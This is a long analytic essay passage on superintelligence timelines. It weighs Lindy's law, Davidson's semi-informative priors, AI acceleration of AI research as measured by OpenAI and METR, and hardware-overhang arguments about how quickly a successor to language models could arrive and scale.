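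Byrnes answered by imagining a different conference, in a world where tens of thousands of experts were spending billions of dollars on cloning a Tyrannosaurus. Enthusiasts expected success in five years and sceptics in fifteen, and some founders of the field feared human extinction. A talk on fences would then seem quite reasonable. When another reader objected that nobody has proof that superintelligence will happen, Byrnes replied that people move a heater away from the curtains without proof that it will start a fire.

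As evidence that superintelligence is distant, Newport wrote in his 2025 essay that the best coding models struggled to produce anything consistently beyond basic demonstrations. Ten months later he was treating agents built on such models as an everyday tool for software developers. He could still be right about superintelligence, but waiting until it looks close works only if he notices in time, and he would have had little warning of this smaller change in coding tools.

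He does point out a similar mistake on the other side. For years, he writes, people in the communities around Yudkowsky asked what would happen *if* superintelligence arrived. After ChatGPT, they began to ask what would happen *when* it did, without having found out how to build it. That shift needs an argument as much as the shift from "not soon" to "never" does.

Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* replies to a call for an international treaty against superintelligence with the subtitle "You can't ban something that doesn't exist." Governments often ban things that don't exist. Many countries prohibit cloning human beings, though nobody is known to have cloned one, and the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids putting nuclear weapons into orbit. A better objection is that lawyers would struggle to define a machine that nobody can yet describe. But that is a reason to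 draft the treaty carefully, and the objection would apply equally if superintelligence were a year away.

Several critics avoid the mistake. Marcus expects superintelligence eventually and has asked for an agency to govern AI since 2023. Byrnes works full time on the safety of a technology he doesn't expect within five years. One of Newport's readers, a computer engineer in cybersecurity, regards language models as very good search engines but still thought it better to consider now what we would do if superintelligence proved possible, and even to try to get treaties in place.

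Bouchard avoids it too, despite giving the most confident forecast in the table. When Byrnes suggested that the real message was that nobody needs to prepare, Bouchard replied that how far ahead to prepare is a separate question, and that someone could consistently favour starting now even if general intelligence were fifty or a hundred years away. Byrnes accepted the logic but thought almost every reader would take the forecast as permission to stop worrying unless Bouchard said otherwise.

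## How long would it take to find a successor?

Bouchard admitted that the doubt about a fast successor was an intuition, and most critics of language models offer no stronger grounds for it. Predicting when somebody will have an idea is difficult because anyone who could describe the idea well enough to date it would already have most of it. The people who have tried therefore base their estimates on how long similar advances took in the past, without considering what the new idea might be.

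### A rule of thumb for near-total ignorance

The simplest attempt is Scott Alexander's, from May 2026. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* he relies on Lindy's law, a rule of thumb which holds that something of unknown lifespan will typically last about as long again as it has lasted already. If a method has gone t₀ years without a successor, the chance that it goes at least t more years is:

**t₀ / (t₀ + t)**

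Alexander explained the reasoning in an earlier post, *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, using a geyser as an example. If you know nothing about geysers and read on a sign that this one last erupted 100,000 years ago, it is very unlikely to erupt in the next hour, because you would have had to arrive at the very end of a very long wait. If you read that it last erupted ten minutes ago, an eruption within the hour is quite likely.

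The formula follows if you assume that you arrived at a random moment in the wait, so that the fraction already gone, f, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If t₀ years have passed, the whole wait is t₀/f years. More than t years remain only if f is below t₀/(t₀ + t), which has probability t₀/(t₀ + t).

The median further wait is therefore t₀, the paradigm's current age, and there is a 25% chance that the wait ends within t₀/3. The transformer is nine years old, so the median wait for its successor is nine years, with a 25% chance of one within three years. Modern deep learning is sixteen years old, so the median wait is sixteen years, with a 25% chance of a successor within a little over five. Alexander's 25% chance of a new paradigm within three to five years comes from these figures.

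Lindy's law also allows for the long delay a critic might expect. It gives a 10% chance that the next advance as big as the transformer takes more than 81 years, and the average wait under this formula is infinite.

### Which clock to read

The answer depends heavily on how big an advance is missing. This table applies the formula to the dates on Alexander's list.

| Missing advance is as big as | Years since | One in four chance within | Even chance within | Chance by the end of 2031 |
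|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models (2024) | 2 | 8 months | 2 years | 71% |
| Transformer (2017) | 9 | 3 years | 9 years | 36% |
| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 | 5 years | 16 years | 24% |
| Multi-layer perceptron (1967) | 59 | 20 years | 59 years | 8% |
| Neural networks (1950s) | About 70 | 23 years | 70 years | 7% |

LeCun would probably choose the second or third row, and Marcus might choose one further down. So the formula can produce a date only from an existing opinion about the size of the missing advance.

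The list is also open to dispute. Several readers of the post were surprised that it left out backpropagation, the method for working out how to adjust each weight in a network, which caught on after a paper in 1986. Others doubted that the transformer was a new paradigm, since it combined ideas already published. The list also leaves out support vector machines, which many researchers preferred to neural networks for years, because they turned out not to lead to language models. Someone making the list in 2005 might well have included them. We choose the landmarks in hindsight, which makes it hard to say when the current wait began. In 2017 the transformer was a better way of translating between languages, and few people would have seen it as a landmark. For the same reason, somebody may already have published the successor without showing how much it can do.

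Readers also objected that the forecast varies wildly depending on when it is made. In 2007 the formula would have given a median of forty years until the next big advance, but deep learning arrived three years later. In 2011 it would have given one year. One reader defended the rule by comparing it to a video game in which defeated enemies occasionally drop a rare item. If you don't know how rare the item is, every hour without it should make you expect a longer wait. That is a good answer to people who think an advance must become "due", but the day after an advance, the formula would still give a median of one day, which isn't sensible.

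Another objection is that Lindy's law ignores the earlier gaps between advances. The five gaps on the list average about fourteen years, but the last four were 43, 7, 5 and 2 years, so the average isn't close to any of those four. A critic who thinks the missing advance is as big as deep learning could reasonably use the 43 years between the multi-layer perceptron and deep learning. If such advances come at random, at a constant average rate of one every 43 years, the chance of one within five years is 11%, less than half of what Lindy's law gives.

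However, backpropagation falls within that gap but isn't counted, and for much of the period researchers lacked the computing power to show what their networks could do. A lack of good enough chips may have caused as much of the delay as a lack of ideas. The most recent gaps suggest a much faster rate, but they separate smaller advances.

*The Sigmoids Won't Save You* recommends Lindy's law only for "conditions of true ignorance", and says that understanding the process would be better. We aren't quite that ignorant about AI research. We also don't ask how long a paradigm will last at random moments. People argue about paradigms most when one has just succeeded, which would make the time elapsed misleadingly short. On the other hand, interest in forecasting AI may grow as general intelligence approaches, so most people who ever ask the question would ask it shortly before general intelligence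 arrives. It is hard to say which effect is larger.

### Learning from seventy years of failure

In *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, written for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, Davidson (2021) asked when general intelligence will arrive by any route, so his estimates include the time to scale a method up as well as the time to find it. He imagined somebody who went into isolation in 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth College launched the field, and who has since learned only how much effort people were putting in and that they hadn't succeeded. He asked what chance this person should give general intelligence of arriving by the end of 2036.

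The obvious tool is Laplace's rule of succession, which gives the next attempt a 1/(n + 2) chance of success after n failures and no successes. If each year counts as one attempt, the 64 failures up to 2020 give a chance of 1 in 66 for the following year, and about 20% for the sixteen years to the end of 2036. This is nearly the same as Alexander's calculation, in which the chance of still waiting after those sixteen years is 64/(64 + 16), or 80%.

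Davidson's criticism of Laplace's rule therefore applies to Lindy's law too. The rule implies that the people at Dartmouth should have expected a 50% chance of success in the first year and 91% within ten. But ambitious projects hardly ever succeed in their first year, and anyone could have known that in 1956.

His remedy is to begin with a chance of 1/N for the first year, where N reflects how hard the task looked before anyone tried it. In its simplest version, the chance for the next year after n failures is 1/(N + n). Written in the form of Alexander's formula, the chance of waiting at least t more years is then very nearly:

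**(N + t₀) / (N + t₀ + t)**

Setting N to zero gives Lindy's law. For general intelligence, Davidson preferred an N between 100 and 1,000 and used 300 as his central value. He based this on the record of ambitious technologies that scientists were deliberately trying to build, technologies that transformed work and society, and famous mathematical conjectures. With N at 300, the probability falls from 20% to 4%.

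The correction is just as useful for Alexander's narrower question. Suppose someone thought in 2017 that an advance as big as the transformer would typically take ten years. Nine years later, their median wait is nineteen more years, and the chance of such an advance by the end of 2031 is 21% instead of 36%. The correction also fixes the absurd one-day forecast, because the day after the transformer appeared, this person would still have expected to wait about ten years. The ten-year figure is only a guess, but Alexander's figure of zero is also a guess and is harder to defend.

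Alexander responds to the worry that the easy ideas have run out by saying that fields gain researchers as they age, which keeps the time between advances roughly constant. He adds that AI has gained researchers at an unprecedented pace, but gives no figures. Davidson is more explicit. He also tried measuring attempts by effort instead of years, counting each 1% increase in the total years of work that researchers have ever done as one attempt. Every new attempt therefore takes more work than the last, and attempts come at a steady rate only if the workforce keeps growing.

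He assumed growth of 11% a year until 2036. At that pace, all the work done so far equals about ten years of work by the current workforce, so if hiring stopped, the rate of attempts would halve in about a decade. Alexander's reply therefore works only while the hiring boom lasts. It also counts everyone in the field, although most new recruits may be improving language models rather than looking for a replacement.

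Davidson's estimate for 2036 rose from 4% to 8% when he counted researchers' work, and to 15% when he counted computing power. After combining the three estimates and allowing for the possibility that general intelligence is impossible, he settled on 8%, with a plausible range from 1% to 18%. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) puts the median date after 2100. Davidson added, in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion of *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, that the 8% would drop to about 4% if general intelligence hadn't arrived by the end of 2028.

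One commenter on the forum LessWrong, where the Epoch AI explainer appeared as *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, called the approach "useless" because nobody can say what a "first trial" at general intelligence would be. Davidson had anticipated this objection. He doesn't believe that research is literally a series of identical attempts, and he argues that other models would give similar results because his choice of inputs determines the answer. That is a fair defence of the mathematics, but the inputs are mostly judgement. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out that the same method should work for mind reading or greatly extending human life, and Davidson agreed. The method would give much the same estimate for mind reading as for AI, so it uses very little of what we know about AI.

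He acknowledges this weakness. In 2021 he thought his near-term figures were too high, because the best systems were nowhere near general intelligence and the method ignored that. The systems of 2026 are far more capable, so most people now have less reason to lower the figures. But a critic who regards language models as a dead end will give their progress little weight, so for that critic a method that ignores it may be about right.

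Even so, Davidson found that decades of failure are not strong evidence that general intelligence is still far off. In his framework, someone who puts the chance of achieving it by 2036 much below 5% would have to believe that in 1956 it already looked likely to take hundreds or thousands of years.

Somebody who expected a hard problem can also end up more optimistic, because years of failure surprise them less. Suppose somebody in 1956 had given a 20% chance to artificial general intelligence being impossible and had otherwise followed Laplace's rule. By 2020, the failures would have made that person 92% sure that it was impossible and left a 1.6% chance of achieving it by 2036. Somebody who also began at 20%, but with a lower first-year chance of success of 1 in 100, would be only 29% sure that it was impossible and would give a 6.3% chance of achieving it by 2036.

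### Are ten or twenty years enough?

Byrnes considers ten or twenty years ample time to find a successor, based on the field's history rather than a formula. AI had become a wildly different field over the ten or twenty years before he wrote in 2023, and he argues that we should expect as much change again.

The record since about 2000 supports Alexander, but the earlier record is less clear. A twenty-year period that began in any year from 1967, just after the multi-layer perceptron, to 1989 contains none of the advances on his list. Whether twenty years has usually been enough therefore depends on whether the list should include backpropagation (1986), which is disputed. If it should, only the periods that began from 1987 to 1989 contain no advance.

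Byrnes has also given some of the best evidence that ideas can take longer than they should. He asked why Judea Pearl's belief propagation, a way of combining uncertain pieces of evidence, appeared in 1982 and not in 1962. Somebody replied that it would have been little use before computers. Byrnes answered that in 1805 Carl Friedrich Gauss already had the basic idea of the fast Fourier transform, a method for breaking a signal into its component frequencies whose modern form dates from 1965. Researchers have also known for decades that people plan by breaking large goals into smaller ones, but in 2023 Byrnes thought nobody had yet made this work well in AI.

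Having enough time for a discovery doesn't make the discovery likely. Byrnes said as much: "Maybe, maybe not. Nobody knows." In a 2026 comment under Alexander's post, he expected superintelligence in 5 to 25 years, but allowed that it might come sooner or later. Lindy's law gives only a 37% chance that an advance as big as deep learning arrives in that range, with 24% before it and 39% after. His forecast is quite confident by comparison. It presumably draws on his private views about what is missing, which outsiders can't check.

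### If several ideas are missing

The estimates above assume that one discovery is enough. Newport thinks the field is "many, many" innovations short of superintelligence, and if he is right, those estimates are far too high. Davidson examined models in which researchers have to complete several steps in order, and after a few decades they gave much the same results as his simpler model. But he left open how many steps people had completed by 2020, so his models allow for the possibility that only one remained, whereas Newport thinks there are more.

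To see how much this matters, suppose that advances as big as the transformer arrive at random, at a constant average rate, and that the median wait for one is nine years. The rate is then (ln 2)/9, or about 0.077 a year, and the average number of advances in t years is m = 0.077t. The chance of at least k of them is:

**1 − e⁻ᵐ(1 + m + m²/2! + … + mᵏ⁻¹/(k − 1)!)**

| Ideas missing | Within 5 years | Within 10 years | Within 20 years |
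|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32% | 54% | 79% |
| 2 | 6% | 18% | 46% |
| 3 | 0.7% | 4% | 20% |
| 5 | Under 0.01% | 0.1% | 2% |

The choice between Lindy's law and a constant rate matters less than the size and number of the missing ideas. For a single idea, Lindy's law gives a 53% chance of finding it within ten years and 69% within twenty, while a constant rate gives 54% and 79%. Under a constant rate, the ten-year figure falls from 54% to 35% if the missing idea is as big as deep learning, with a median wait of sixteen years, and from 54% to 4% if three ideas are missing instead of one. Davidson's estimates are much lower than Alexander's, but they are close to the table's figures for two or three missing ideas.

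This is the best argument that a successor is far away, but Newport doesn't develop it. If five advances as big as the transformer are missing, we need not expect a successor by 2031, and probably not by 2046.

But the ideas still needed may be smaller than the transformer, which depended on several earlier ones. Researchers introduced attention in machine translation in 2014, and a year later others published the shortcut connections that make very deep networks trainable. Someone could have said correctly in 2013 that language models needed three new ideas, and the third, the transformer, came four years later. If the median wait for each idea is two years instead of nine, the chance of finding three within five years rises from 0.7% to 25%, and within ten years from 4% to 67%. Many advances are smaller still. In a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, entrants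 cut the time fifteenfold with 21 innovations.

Marcus seems to have fairly small ideas in mind. He says six years of the right research might have been enough, which he probably wouldn't say if he thought each of his four goals was as hard as inventing the transformer.

The table also assumes that the ideas come one after another. If separate groups can search for three ideas at once, each with a median of nine years, the chance of finding all three within twenty years is 49% instead of 20%. Some ideas can't be pursued this way, because researchers don't see the second problem until they have solved the first. Help from language models could raise all these chances. Scaling up a successor would also take time, so dangerous AI would come later than the discovery.

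Nobody knows how many ideas are missing, and that uncertainty is less reassuring than confidence that many are. Someone who thinks one, two and three missing ideas are equally likely gets a 13% chance of finding them all within five years, and more than four fifths of that comes from the case in which only one is missing. Someone who is 80% sure that five are missing, but gives a 20% chance that only one is, still gets 6%.

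## Would language models speed the search for their own replacement?

These forecasts are based mostly on a history in which people looked for new methods without help from AI. Researchers now have a great deal of that help. Language models could shorten the search for general intelligence without ever becoming general themselves, so a critic who calls them a dead end still has to account for their use as a research tool.

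### Which parts of the search can they do?

Finding a successor paradigm involves seeing what current methods lack, thinking of a mechanism that might supply it, writing the code, running small trials, working out why most of them failed, and trying the successful ones on a larger scale. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) uses a similar scheme from Epoch AI, which divides AI research into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing ideas, building code and datasets, running experiments, analysing the results and communicating them. Between January and August, OpenAI's researchers used agents more for every kind of work, but high-level planning remained a tiny share of the agents' output.

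Of the ways language models help AI researchers, building and running experiments should carry over most easily to a search for a different kind of system. Most unusual ideas fail, and a researcher may spend weeks on code before finding that out. If an agent can write the code in an afternoon, the researcher can try more ideas. The agent doesn't need to be able to do what the new method is meant to do. Agents also save time fixing broken experiments. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours for colleagues who needed that help, but attendance fell in 2026 and one team stopped holding them.

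Theorem proving could help in a narrower way. A proof might show that a proposed learning rule always settles on an answer, or that no method of a certain type can work, which would spare researchers many failed experiments. The AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture also shows that a model can find a construction that specialists had missed. But a person posed that conjecture and everybody agreed on what would count as a proof, while the goal of finding something better than language models is much vaguer.

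Posing the right question may therefore stay a human job for longer. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed over half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists who used ChatGPT. The scientists often asked it to suggest directions to explore, but when developing a specific research question, they typically supplied the question and asked for help refining or judging it. This is evidence about scientists' habits rather than the models' abilities, and scientists may be slow to hand over the part of the job they like best.

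LeCun, Marcus and other critics have already done some of this work by describing, over many years, what language models lack. If they are right, researchers already know roughly where to look. But researchers still have to turn these criticisms into questions that an experiment can answer.

### What OpenAI and METR measured

In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated how often its agents completed researchers' tasks without human help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). The mix of tasks also changed, so part of the improvement may have come from researchers learning what to delegate.

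Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded at 79% of jobs that involved monitoring a training run but failed at 75% of complex programming tasks for inference (running a finished model for its users). A search for a successor would involve both kinds of work. Spotting that a training run has gone wrong is probably a similar job for many kinds of neural network. But a new kind of model might need new code to run efficiently, and agents would have fewer examples to learn from.

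OpenAI also interviewed researchers, who complained about the agents' research judgment and about "AI slop". They said that the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra came from people, but that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped generate key insights about pretraining for the later GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that their own edge in ideas would last. OpenAI's success rates describe work within the current paradigm, since its researchers work on improving language models. The researchers' comment about Codex's role in the pretraining insights is more relevant to a search for a new paradigm, but it is anecdotal.

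METR looked at the results of research as well as the activity. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. They then used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index to compare how fast the company's models had improved since October 2025 with how fast they improved between March 2024 and October 2025.

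Scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the old rate, but said it would not be surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. One possible reason is that the earlier scores of Anthropic's models understated their ability, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was.

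How much of this came from AI is harder to establish, because there is no record of Anthropic doing the same research without it. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80% of it to AI help. If the pace rose by 90% and AI accounts for 80% of that increase, AI help alone made progress about 70% faster. Outsiders can't check the attribution, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers.

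METR's study also measures progress within the current paradigm, even more narrowly than OpenAI's, because it relies on language models' scores. A company can improve a known method twice as fast without getting any closer to finding a different one.

### Can agents do open-ended research?

Agents seem to be getting better at loosely defined work, according to Anthropic's own figures. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude succeeded 76% of the time on the company's hardest and least specified programming tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points from six months earlier. The Rundown AI reports that by August Claude was leading 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work, up from under 1% in February. Claude was counted as leading if it completed most of a task from a broad prompt while a person supervised. Claude itself supplied some of the ratings used to calculate the 26% figure.

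These figures, like OpenAI's, describe work within the current paradigm, and people still set the tasks. Searching for a new paradigm also requires deciding which questions deserve years of work.

Two tests from August 2026 had less favorable results. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* found that leading agents still struggled with open-ended research. Its researchers called the findings tentative and planned to test newer models. They also said they were known for taking a side in the debate on recursive self-improvement, and they recruited collaborators who didn't all share their views. In *AI4AI-Bench* (2026), coding agents had four hours on a graphics chip to improve the training algorithm in each of ten research projects. They sometimes succeeded, but not reliably, and whether they could attempt the task at all depended almost entirely on how much thinking they were allowed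 to do. Changing a training algorithm is a small change of method, so this task is closer to inventing a paradigm than monitoring is.

These findings are compatible with Anthropic's figures, because a supervisor can correct an agent before one mistake ruins the whole project.

### An old trope, an ordinary tool and a shortage of chips

Newport dismisses recursive self-improvement as an old trope and calls it "a rhetorical crutch" for people who want to avoid the technical details. That complaint is weaker now that companies and outside evaluators publish success rates and confidence intervals. The measurements don't show that language models can program a superintelligence without people, which is the claim he was attacking, but the search can speed up without that. Even if people supply every important idea, the search will take less time if agents save them enough work on everything else.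 Newport could accept this and still believe that superintelligence is far away, though perhaps less far than he thought.

Byrnes made a more modest objection in 2023, after a reader suggested that language models would speed up all sorts of research, including research into the algorithms that might replace them. He replied that he put coding and research assistants in the same category as PyTorch, a toolkit for building neural networks, and Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions. He thought assistants would make people more productive, as those tools do, but didn't expect them to be "wildly more impactful". He was using GPT-4 only for copyediting at the time.

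The data from 2026 weaken this comparison more than they weaken the other objections. Nobody could leave PyTorch to do half a day's work on its own. By October, OpenAI's median researcher was using $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices. The Rundown AI reports that in a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically have given up 40% of their team's staff for three months of access to frontier agents. But Byrnes's comparison is a little less dismissive than it sounds, since PyTorch and similar tools may have sped up the field a good deal. He could also reply that agents help most with methods people have already written about, and that the ideas he thinks are missing are not among them.

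The objection that has held up best is that experiments take time and computing power, however quickly an agent writes the code. OpenAI says that in its own work, the tasks that are hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' time and become the bottlenecks, and that computing power already limits progress. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but OpenAI also had far more computing power than in 2025, so agents alone don't explain the record.

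Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. The objection would also weaken if AI learned to choose experiments better than people do, because well-chosen experiments get more out of the same chips.

The search for a new paradigm is also hard because a promising method can look worse than the old one at small scale. Researchers who preferred support vector machines to neural networks had good reasons, given the data and chips of the time, and better-chosen small experiments might not have changed their minds. An agent that keeps whatever scores best after four hours could easily discard the next paradigm unless a person insists on keeping it.

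### What if AI doubles the speed of half the search?

Suppose that finding a successor would take ten years without AI, and that agents would double the speed of the work that fills five of those years but wouldn't help with the rest. Those five years would shrink to two and a half, so the search would take seven and a half years in total.

More generally, if AI makes a share *a* of the search *s* times as fast, a wait of T years becomes:

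**T(1 − a + a/s)**

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much a faster component will speed up a whole machine. This table applies it to a ten-year wait.

| Share of the search that AI speeds up | Twice as fast | Ten times as fast | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 9 years | 8.2 years | 8 years |
| 50% | 7.5 years | 5.5 years | 5 years |
| 80% | 6 years | 2.8 years | 2 years |

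Even if AI made half of the search instant, the wait would still be five years. The top row, where AI hardly matters, fits the view that the difficulty lies almost entirely in having the right idea, while the bottom row fits the view that good ideas are common and testing them takes most of the time. None of the measurements from 2026 shows which row is right, because they don't show how much of the search for a new paradigm is spent finding ideas and how much is spent testing them.

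Cutting every wait by a quarter, as in the example, moderately raises the chances worked out earlier. If one idea as big as the transformer is missing, with a median wait of nine years, the chance of finding it within five years rises from 32% to 40%. If three are missing, the chance of finding them all within ten years rises from 4% to 9%. Someone who believes that several large ideas are missing can therefore accept that AI speeds up research and still expect a long wait.

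Part of the gain may also be in the baseline already. Fields have needed ever more researchers to keep making advances at a steady rate, so AI might partly replace hiring that is built into the historical pattern. *New Paradigms Won't Save You* argues instead that research will speed up beyond the historical pattern once AI contributes. Most scientists also expect AI to help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026) describes a survey in which 250 respondents imagined an important discovery in their field that would take ten years without AI. Nearly all of them guessed that AI would bring it sooner.

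### What would a plateau do to this help?

If language models stopped improving tomorrow, agents would still write experiment code and watch training runs as well as they do now. The wait in the example would therefore stay at seven and a half years rather than return to ten.

It might shrink a little further, because people are still learning to use the tools. The median OpenAI researcher used a little over $600 worth of agents a day in mid-August and $2,400 worth in October. Few people could learn to make the best use of four times as much help in two months.

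A plateau would, however, prevent the runaway acceleration that worries people most, because acceleration compounds only if each generation of models is better at research than the last. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, points out that if the acceleration does compound, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

If language models are a dead end but have not reached a plateau, they will become more helpful in the search for their replacement. Anthropic tests each new model on how much faster it can make training code run. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and that the unreleased Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A model could keep getting better at such work without ever becoming generally intelligent. Critics who accept the progress of 2026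 but still call language models a dead end should therefore expect a shorter search than critics who think progress has stopped.

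## Would hardware built for language models serve a successor?

A successor paradigm would not be dangerous as soon as it was shown to work. The transformer was introduced for translation in 2017, and ChatGPT came five years later. Even a critic who expects a successor to be discovered soon could hope for a similar delay between its discovery and any danger. The usual reply is that the delay would be much shorter this time because companies have already built the computers.

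### Five years from the transformer to ChatGPT

To scale up a method, developers have to buy chips, house them in a building with enough electricity, write software that lets thousands of them work on one model, and collect data. They then have to learn which settings still work at the larger size and run the training, which takes weeks or months. Having more chips helps a great deal with some of this work but hardly at all with the rest.

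In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Alexander argues that most of the five years went into scaling up, "and we've already scaled up". The dates only partly support him. OpenAI published the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 in 2020. ChatGPT ran on a descendant of that model, and further training, including on human feedback, did much to turn it into a useful product. On a generous count, hardware accounts for three of the five years. The other two went largely into learning what to do with models that were already very large.

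Even in the years when hardware mattered most, growth in AI training depended on more than chip production. Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips has grown by a factor of about 2.3 a year since 2019. The computing power used to train the most notable models has grown by a factor of 4.1 a year since 2010, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). Over three years, those rates multiply the chips' total computing power by 12 and the computing power used for training by 69. Companies achieved the faster growth mainly by building larger machines, which required money and a belief that bigger models would be worth it. OpenAI's paper on scaling, which gave them a reason to believe this, came out only in 2020.

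That paper also contained a mistake that extra chips would not have prevented. It advised developers with more computing power to use most of it for bigger models and relatively little for more data. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind found that model size and data should grow at the same rate. The two approaches perform about equally well at the sizes OpenAI had tested, but their results diverge at larger sizes. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) estimates that by 2023 the correction had cut the computing power needed by a factor of 3.7. A new paradigm would presumably bring its own mistakes that look harmless in small experiments.

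Reasoning models spread much faster. OpenAI released its first in September 2024, Google released an experimental one in December, and the Chinese company DeepSeek and Anthropic followed in January and February 2025. But the three that followed OpenAI already had strong language models, the chips to run them and working software. They added a stage of training that OpenAI had already shown worked. A company adopting a different basic method might have to train its first models from nothing, with untested software and no settled idea of what good data looks like. Five months is therefore closer to a minimum than to a forecast of how long such a method would take to spread.

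### The overhang argument

A hardware overhang exists when the world has more computing power than a method needs, so anyone who finds the method can scale it up at once. Alexander expects one and thinks that if somebody invents a new paradigm in 2030, any leading company willing to bet on it could quickly supply enough computing power to train models the size of a human brain. He also suggests that the new method would start wherever language models had stopped and improve at the same rate.

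The capacity is large. Epoch AI measures it in H100-equivalents, named after the Nvidia chip most widely used in 2023 and 2024. By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s, of which perhaps 12 to 16 million were running, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Raw computing capacity grew 2.6 times in a year, according to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (November 2026). If that growth continued, the total has now passed 50 million.

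New supply is growing at a similar rate. Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You found in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026) that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. That is slower than the roughly sixfold growth of 2023, but the quantities are now much bigger. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Broadcom shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents of Google-designed TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026. By comparison, OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents in total at the end of 2025.

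A company with one million H100-equivalents could carry out dozens of GPT-4-scale training runs at once, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta each had roughly that many or more by the end of 2025. A single large run is easiest when the chips are in one place, and Epoch AI found that the computing capacity of the largest data centre had doubled every seven months since August 2024.

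The leading language models also need less computing power than outsiders had assumed. In December 2026 Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used no more than 10²⁶ operations in training, and many used considerably less. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) notes that the figure includes both pretraining and the later stages of training. A commenter replied that Anthropic's largest models may still have used more. The largest run that Epoch AI lists, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations.

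An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second in a number format common in training, and a well-run project might achieve 40% of that. At that speed, 100,000 H100s would complete 10²⁶ operations in about a month. OpenAI had 17 times as many at the end of 2025.

However, developing a model takes more than the final training run. In 2024, most of OpenAI's research computing went to experiments. Kaplan's low figure also comes after nine years of improvements to transformers, and early versions of a new method would probably waste far more computing. A company would therefore need enough capacity to fail many times, and the largest companies now have it.

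Little of this capacity is idle. Sevilla found in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for tokens, the pieces of text that models process, was growing much faster than supply. A company scaling up a successor would have to take chips from its customers or its other research. But about half of OpenAI's computing power went to research and training in 2025, so it could have redirected hundreds of thousands of chips without taking any from customers.

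### How much computing power does general intelligence need?

Byrnes makes a stronger version of the overhang argument. In 2023 he saw strong reasons to expect that, with better algorithms, GPT-4's scale or much less would be plenty for transformative AI. Later, in *Foom & Doom 1*, he guessed that a single gaming graphics card could train an AI with human ability from scratch and then run it at human speed. The training would take a thousandth of the computing power used to train language models in 2022.

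He bases this largely on his view that the brain performs fewer operations a second than one good chip. He also guesses that going from a seemingly irrelevant program to superintelligence would take 0 to 30 person-years of research, which is at most a year's work for a team of thirty. If he is right, scaling up would take almost no time. Nobody would need the data centres to train the first dangerous system, but the data centres could run an enormous number of copies of it. Tens of thousands of people and organisations could also train their own, so watching the largest data centres would do little to slow the technology down.

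One reader of the essay gave a less extreme estimate, that a human brain performs perhaps 3 × 10²³ operations in a lifetime. In 2025 that much computing cost about $200,000.

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) puts the computing requirement far higher. It treats a real neuron as about 1,000 times as complex as an artificial one, and estimates that a person's senses supply about 10,000 times as much training data as the chip company Cerebras had assumed in an earlier calculation. The computation needed for training rises roughly with the size of the model multiplied by the amount of data, so the two corrections together would raise the requirement ten-million-fold.

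These estimates are all guesses about an algorithm that nobody has written. Sensory data may also be a poor guide, since people who are blind from birth receive far less of it and are just as intelligent. But the size of the requirement makes a great difference to the wait. If a successor needs R times the available computing power, and capacity grows g-fold a year, the wait for hardware in years is:

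**ln R / ln g**

When R is 1 or less, there is no wait, which is what the overhang argument assumes. With growth of 2.5 times a year, a tenfold shortage lasts two and a half years, a hundredfold shortage five, and a ten-million-fold shortage nearly eighteen. The longer waits may be underestimates. Epoch AI points out that spending on AI chips and data centres is already approaching $1 trillion a year and may not keep growing so fast.

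### Do better methods only show their worth at scale?

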